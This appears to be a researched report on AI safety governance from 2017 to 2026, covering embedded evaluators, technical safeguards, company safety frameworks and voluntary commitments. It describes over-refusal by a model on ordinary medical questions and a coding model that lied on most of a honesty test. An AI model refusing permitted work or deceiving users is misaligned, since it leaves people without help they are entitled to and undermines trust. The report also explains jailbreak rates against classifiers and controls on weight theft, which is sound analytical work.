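| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Results on released models only. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
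| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers analyse what happens inside models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's first reports from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, came out on 5 November and show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. In August Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

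An outsider without this access could hardly have made that correction, but readers can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers know how much of the evidence is missing only because METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

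OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent oversight, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

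### Proposals that governments and companies did not adopt

*Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that suggested the 10^26 figure, also discussed licensing frontier developers. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme that September, but Congress never passed one.

Other ideas did no better. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer paused. Researchers also wanted cloud companies to verify who was renting large amounts of computing power. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024, but the Biden administration left office without finishing it. Nobody keeps a full list of failed proposals, so the share of think-tank ideas that become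 safeguards is unknown, though probably small.

### Whether companies took only what suited them

The record mostly supports this objection where adoption was voluntary. The first RSP placed little immediate burden on Anthropic, which wrote that the commitments concerned future, more powerful models and did "not alter current uses of Claude". Companies also adopted the easier parts of the idea more widely. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison included protections for deployed models and a plan for updating the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven committed companies to tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

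METR's 2023 proposal had already called RSPs a first step and predicted that voluntary commitments would be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". The best reply to the objection is that these commitments gave legislators something to make compulsory. The resulting laws also applied to companies that had made no commitments, although the American laws left out the promise to stop.

Chip controls are a counterexample. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost sales to them but could not block them, because the government could use powers it already had. Biden's compute threshold also needed no company's consent, but no model known at the time had used enough compute to reach it. A rule may be easier to get adopted if it takes effect only later.

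### Funders and staff in common

Some of the people outside Anthropic who contributed to the framework idea had ties to the company. When Anthropic published its first RSP, Christiano and Matheny, who by then was head of RAND, were two of the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The trustees held no financial stake in Anthropic. Matheny left the trust that December, and Christiano left in April 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

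Funding also connects these bodies. METR relies on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR also gets money from AISI, which it works with, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, used to oversee grants for AI safety research at Open Philanthropy.

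One reply is that some overlap was unavoidable in 2023 because very few people knew enough to do this work. Another is that METR has published findings its hosts would not have chosen, as it did in November. Both replies are reasonable, but shared funders and colleagues could still affect which questions a group thinks are worth asking, and readers could not detect that from any single report.

Dependence on access seems the more serious problem. An evaluator can find new donors, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI, and the company also decides whether to expand that access later. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires the same access as an employee, but in November it accepted considerably less, in what it called a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation. A government that guaranteed access would remove much of this dependence. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic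 has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

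## Technical safeguards from universities and company laboratories

Think tanks and evaluation groups mostly produced rules and tests. The protections in deployed models came from technical research, and employees of AI companies did more of that research than people often assume.

| Safeguard | Early publication | First large deployment | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind | January 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3 service | 4 years 7 months |
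| Model cards | October 2018, Google and the University of Toronto | November 2019, Google Cloud | 13 months |
| Classifiers on a chatbot's input and output | October 2020, Facebook | November 2022, ChatGPT | 2 years 1 month |
| Watermarks in generated text | January 2023, University of Maryland | May 2024, Google's Gemini | 16 months |
| Removal of harmful training data | August 2021, Cohere (toxic text) | May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o (weapons-related text) | 2 years 9 months |

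### Training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word of web text, which doesn't make it helpful or careful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts it using people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, demonstrated the modern form on video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their picks by scoring each clip:

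P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a clip's chance to 73%. The main system then practised until it earned high scores. People judged less than 1% of what it did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The basic idea of learning from human feedback came from academic research, and OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts the history with TAMER, a 2008 system from the University of Texas.

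OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were now the default, after testing with customers that began in January 2021. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This preference probably did more for adoption than safety did. The new models stated fewer falsehoods and were slightly less toxic, but they didn't produce significantly less sexual or violent content, which was already rare. OpenAI also warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse. ChatGPT used nearly the same method, and RLHF is now one of several training stages after the initial one.

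### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page document that states what a model is for and how often it fails, broken down by factors such as age, sex and skin type. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, partly in response to a finding by Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, which helps explain why the company adopted model cards quickly. Google published its first two cards for products, covering face detection and object detection, in November 2019, and *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019) named the paper as the inspiration.

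A model card doesn't change the model, so it protects people only if a buyer or regulator acts on it. Many cards contain little information they can act on. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 was much more detailed and included results from several outside testing groups. For open-weight models, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections frequently rely on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested for such content.

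### Classifiers

Facebook's researchers described the now-standard arrangement in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). One classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and if either looks unsafe, the chatbot gives a stock answer or changes the subject. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader system that OpenAI trained to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with its moderation tool three months later.

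Those categories are too coarse for weapons, because a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask similar questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. A language model uses the rules to generate many example conversations, and the classifiers are trained on them. Including harmless examples as well as harmful ones improved robustness by over 40%. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing required by 23.7%. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections.

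Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design that needs less computation. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that sees the request and the answer together. This adds about 1% to the computation required. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one high-risk vulnerability. Google had also added probes to Gemini by the time it published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal introduced probes in 2016 to study what neural networks learn, rather than as a safeguard.

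### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In the University of Maryland scheme, a secret rule uses the previous token to pick a random half of the vocabulary, called green, and the model leans slightly towards green tokens. Anyone who knows the rule can count them. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

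With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is about 5.7, and unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 100 million tries.

Google DeepMind began watermarking images with its SynthID system in August 2023 and extended it to Gemini's text the following May. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists "strong watermark protection" among the company's achievements. However, a text watermark weakens if another model rewrites the passage, and watermark detection can't identify text from a model that never added one. California, the EU and China have since passed laws that require marks on some AI-generated content.

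OpenAI had a watermarking scheme even earlier. Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist on leave at the company, described it publicly in November 2022. OpenAI had still not released it in August 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a company survey in which nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

### Removing hazardous training data

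Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by scoring each document with a word list or a classifier and removing the worst before training. This technique has no clear inventor. Google removed web pages containing listed obscene words from a training set in 2019, and researchers at the Canadian company Cohere published a subtler method for filtering toxic text in 2021.

Filtering of weapons-related material from training data began before most of the research on it was published. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that its open-weight gpt-oss models reused filters from GPT-4o, a model it had released 15 months earlier. The same month, the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and academic co-authors published a much more thorough test of such filtering. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without documents on dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up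 to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the removed material, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

### Counting safety research

The amount of safety research credited to universities depends heavily on the definition of safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broad definition that covered technical and policy work to reduce harm or make models more reliable, before or after release. They found 795 such papers from six American universities and 383 from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Safety also made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). The sample leaves out all other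 universities, so the totals don't show how safety research is divided across the whole field.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrower definition, which covers frontier models and misalignment but puts fairness and truthfulness in separate categories. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, using the title and abstract. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3%) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 107 had authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the papers, so most presumably came from universities, although the study gives no total for universities and missed some affiliations.

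*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers more conferences and found 1,282 safety papers in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. It separately counted 1,213 AI ethics papers in 2025. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, counted about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, with Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers. The narrow conference count was 215 papers for 2019 to 2023. ETO searched far more publications, but much of that gap must come from its very broad definition of safety.

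Publication counts also don't reliably show who builds safeguards. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their set of 1,178, even though companies rely on filters every day.

### Finding faults and writing tests

Academics have also produced safeguards by publishing faults that companies then fixed. In 2018 Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that face analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the products and reported in January 2019 that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. Nobody had measured those two companies earlier, so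 they may have improved too, but the comparison is still unusually good evidence that publication caused a fix.

It is often harder to tell whether a study influenced a company's safeguards. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reported that the model refused ordinary medical exam questions and routine cases of inherited disease. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the biology classifier, with advice from outside experts, so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. It is unclear whether the study influenced this change.

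University researchers also write tests that companies adopt. OpenAI used TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts as part of its evaluation of its first feedback-trained models. Two Oxford researchers wrote TruthfulQA with a colleague at OpenAI, and RealToxicityPrompts came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The Future of Life Institute uses two Stanford benchmarks when it grades companies. A test gives developers a score to improve and lets outsiders compare developers, but a developer can ignore a bad score, or train for the test and neglect whatever it doesn't measure.

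### What academics and companies lack

Academics' main obstacle is lack of access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), companies typically give outside evaluators limited access to the model, limited technical information and little time. In the Fable 5 medical study, researchers could only send questions and read answers, so they couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the biology classifier or from a safeguard Anthropic had never described. Outsiders also rarely see records of how people use a model, which they would need to study harm after release.

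Computing power is a second obstacle. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 80 years, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Limited computing power hardly affects benchmark writing, but it greatly restricts work on data removal, because the only full test of that method is to train a model from scratch.

Researchers who test a model without permission also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that it should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and should apply only to people who responsibly disclose what they find. Companies could offer most of this by contract, without a new law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*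 (2026) suggests writing similar protection into agreements with evaluators who work inside companies, but that would not protect academics whom no company has invited.

Companies have the models, the chips and the usage records, but little reason to publish bad results. A log of a chatbot manipulating its users could become evidence in a lawsuit. After splitting credit for joint work, Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers and 16 university papers on topics such as persuasion, flattery and addiction. Companies do publish some of their failures. Anthropic described two kinds of attack that still worked against its first constitutional classifiers, although it did so while announcing a replacement that resisted them better.

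### Whether universities invent and only developers install

The first half of this claim overstates the role of universities. They supplied the early ideas behind RLHF, the probes and a leading watermark, but company researchers turned RLHF into a practical method, wrote most of the model cards paper and published the chatbot classifier. Universities seem to have contributed more by creating tests and reporting problems.

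Only the developer can change a model whose parameters are private, but a business that builds a product on that model can still add its own filter around it. If a model's parameters are public, outsiders can change the model too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier trained from written rules. Its parameters are public, so a hospital or a small company could put it in front of whatever model it runs.

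EleutherAI's filtered models are a stronger exception, because the nonprofit and its partners built the safeguard into the models themselves, and users can't simply switch it off. But these models were far smaller than frontier models, and only a developer with frontier-scale computing power could build the same safeguard into a frontier model.

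## The safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves

Only a frontier developer can build safeguards into its own frontier models, so how it decides when a model needs them matters a great deal. For most of the period, no law governed how companies made that decision. At first they decided case by case, and from 2023 some used written frameworks of the kind METR had proposed.

### GPT-2's staged release

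In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs, but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed worries including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. The company released only a much smaller version and withheld the training data and training code. It admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It mainly hoped to allow more time for discussion.

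OpenAI then released four sizes of the model over nine months, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters, partly because many others could already train something similar. At the same time, it shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security. It released the full model that November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that the company could not be aware of all threats.

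Either the danger was small all along, or the delay helped people prepare for it. The first explanation seems more likely, because OpenAI itself expected the risk of misuse to rise if such models became more reliable and coherent. A staged release can also fail if the model leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

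OpenAI set no rule in advance for releasing GPT-2. It never specified what ability would lead it to withhold a model permanently, or what finding would clear one for release. In the later frameworks, companies try to answer those questions before a model exists.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It has five main steps:

1. Name a risk. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
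2. Set a capability threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It counts as "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
3. Test the model. Staff run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what the model knows. Each test has a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Outside experts may then investigate further.
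4. Apply the matching protection. A model rated High in biology needs strong safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security around its weights. OpenAI has not yet worked out what protections a Critical model would need, so it promises to halt further development of any such model until it has.
5. Decide on release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

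Other companies follow this pattern to varying degrees. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared. Cohere's framework is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and has little on catastrophes.

The thresholds are usually the weakest part of these frameworks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the biology threshold could refer to helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. No test score can settle which is meant, so somebody at the company has to judge, and OpenAI says it relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

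The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every Claude model was at ASL-2 until 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 protections. These included rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and constitutional classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

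ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's weights, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need more than two days to copy it, which would give the company time to notice.

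Anthropic called the activation proactive because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. But its framework, the RSP, required the higher standard both for models that reached the threshold and for models that the company had not yet determined were far enough below it. Once Anthropic could not rule out the danger, it had little choice under the framework. It did choose to prepare early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started on ASL-3 when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it.

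This is probably the best evidence that a framework changed what a company did. The policy required protections to be ready before the company could sell a model that might need them, which gave engineers a deadline.

Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. Eight days before the launch, it amended the RSP so that ASL-3 security no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access and skill. On launch day, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

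### OpenAI treats its models as "High" in biology

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and chose the classification as a precaution.

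The test results were mixed:

- On questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, the model scored below the median expert's 42%.
- On virology troubleshooting it beat the average human score of 40%, but so did every other model tested, including the much older GPT-4o.
- The biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It got four right, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model.
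- Seven outside experts saw substantial potential to help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could add up to a crossing.

The framework did not require OpenAI to classify the model as High. It defines High by what a model can do and, unlike Anthropic's policy, does not automatically impose the stricter protections when the company is unsure. OpenAI could have argued from the same results that the model fell short of High, but once it chose the label, the framework required the safeguards. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same label that August, in nearly the same words.

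*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, another LessWrong analysis, notes that OpenAI's safety case for a model now depended on its safeguards, when it had previously depended on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. If the safeguards fail, OpenAI can no longer rely on the earlier argument. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers.

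### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

The most drastic of the three restrictions did not result from a framework. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The model proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The Future of Life Institute says it found thousands of such flaws, and that some runs cost under $50.

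On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that this decision did not stem from the RSP's requirements. The company concluded in its RSP assessment that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy set thresholds for both known and new biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It had no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that worried Anthropic most that spring.

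As with GPT-2, the developer gave trusted partners access first, but this time the evidence of danger was much stronger. Anthropic similarly divided access in June, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners.

### Scoring the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

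They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion. So companies could improve a lot by adopting commitments a competitor has already made, but even this composite framework would miss almost half of what SaferAI wants.

| Area | Best practice of all peers combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who audits | 75% | 20% |
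| Treatment, meaning the protections | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis, including how much risk is acceptable | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow most easily from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

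The study scores what companies wrote, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its documents. Holding back Mythos Preview would not have raised Anthropic's score, because no commitment in its framework called for it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that they mostly checked whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors at SaferAI, and graders with a different view of good risk management might rank the companies differently.

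### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade conduct as well. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, including tests that companies ran, benchmark results, whistleblowing and military use. Seven outside experts graded the evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, failed.

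The institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. Besides the 2023 letter calling for a pause, it organised a statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Some of the graders are also advocates, such as Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

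I would not dismiss the grades for that reason, since two of 37 indicators can hardly explain the difference between a C+ and an F.

The index and the SaferAI study also both rank Anthropic first, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The index grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, and both give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, as Anthropic does.

### Who decides whether a company broke its own rules

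Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, collects several disputes that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has followed. Three of them concern specific releases:

| Release | The company's rule | What happened | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment if a model lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | The model scored 71.9%, a week after xAI published the rule | The rule didn't apply to a coding model |
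| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that can also act alone for long periods |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | The score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, with no new published evaluation | Earlier evaluations applied, and Google had run additional ones |

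xAI's defence is the least convincing, because a coding agent that lies can do more damage than a chatbot that lies. OpenAI has a slightly better case. Its framework does mention long-range autonomy when it describes the cyber risk. But the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition, and another passage calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any tracked category. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear, and the text mostly supports them. The Google dispute is harder to judge from outside, since it depends on which model was running and on tests that Google did not publish.

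Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deployed" a significantly more capable model. It published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the delay was probably a breach, though the policy never defined public deployment.

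The policy also set a 30-day deadline for certain models in internal use, and Anthropic published 42 days after internal use began. The same critique finds no clear breach of this deadline, because the 30 days run from when Anthropic "determines" that a model poses significant extra risk, and the policy did not say when it had to make that determination. The delay probably did little harm, but Anthropic controlled when its deadline started.

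No independent body could settle any of these disputes before the model shipped. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about risk. At OpenAI, employees can report suspected violations, but the company investigates them itself. Evaluators working inside the companies can now report some problems, but they cannot rule on them.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner than the RSP, so a breach of the RSP would not necessarily break the law. Gallagher compares company-written frameworks with American financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards, so a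 public company can't write the rules that its auditor applies.

### Beyond the law, by their own measure

The companies went further than the law required. Anthropic activated ASL-3 and OpenAI first used its High label before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California passed SB 53. No law required Anthropic to limit Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, and doing so presumably reduced its sales. Companies also understood their models better than legislators did. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, argues that technologists should lead because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

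But the same companies chose the risks, set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and judged the results, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original RSP, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, the room for bias is growing as models become too capable for the tests to measure. Mythos Preview got top marks on many of Anthropic's most objective evaluations, which left the company relying more on staff impressions and noisy trends. Anthropic also admitted that it found oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

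No framework stopped a general release in the three main cases. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent went on sale with extra protections, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for reasons outside its framework. The frameworks seem to have worked best as planning tools, when a company could build the protection in time and still launch its product. There is much less reason to expect companies to follow them when the only safe option is to stop, particularly since several leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause.

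Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own. The policy recommends that third parties govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide which of their safety arguments are good enough.

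## Promises made to governments at the White House and at summits

Most of the twelve companies with a safety framework published theirs after governments asked developers for one. Britain and South Korea, which collected the promises, had no law requiring frameworks.

### How a government gets a promise without a law

Officials usually start by inviting the leading developers to a public event and agreeing on a text with them beforehand. A company that already does most of what it would be promising loses little by signing. Once the government publishes the list of signatories, a rival that didn't sign may have to explain why. A deadline gives journalists a date to check whether companies have kept their promises. Companies also sign because they expect the alternative to be a law they will like less. When the White House announced the first promises from AI companies in July 2023, it was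 already drafting the executive order that President Biden signed that October.

Breaking such a promise carries no legal penalty, and a government that has advertised a pledge has little reason to announce that the pledge failed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official page for the largest of these pledges. Its last listed update, on 7 February 2025, added new signatories three days before the companies' deadline. Nonprofits such as METR and the Midas Project tracked which companies had delivered. The UK's safety institute did help companies comply by publishing advice on how to write a framework, in Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson's *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*.

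### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included testing models with internal and external red teams, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who report faults, and marking AI-generated audio and images.

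Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average is given as 52% in the published version and 53% in an earlier draft, where the listed company scores average 52.5%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

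The study scores companies on what they disclose, so the 11 companies with zeros may have protected their weights without saying so publicly. Withholding some details is reasonable because they could help a thief. But each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

The method can also score companies too highly. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, although it was unclear whether they shared anything about risks there.

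Nobody scored the companies before July 2023, so the study can't show how much the promises changed their behavior. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored about 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the leading companies were partly promising the White House things they already did.

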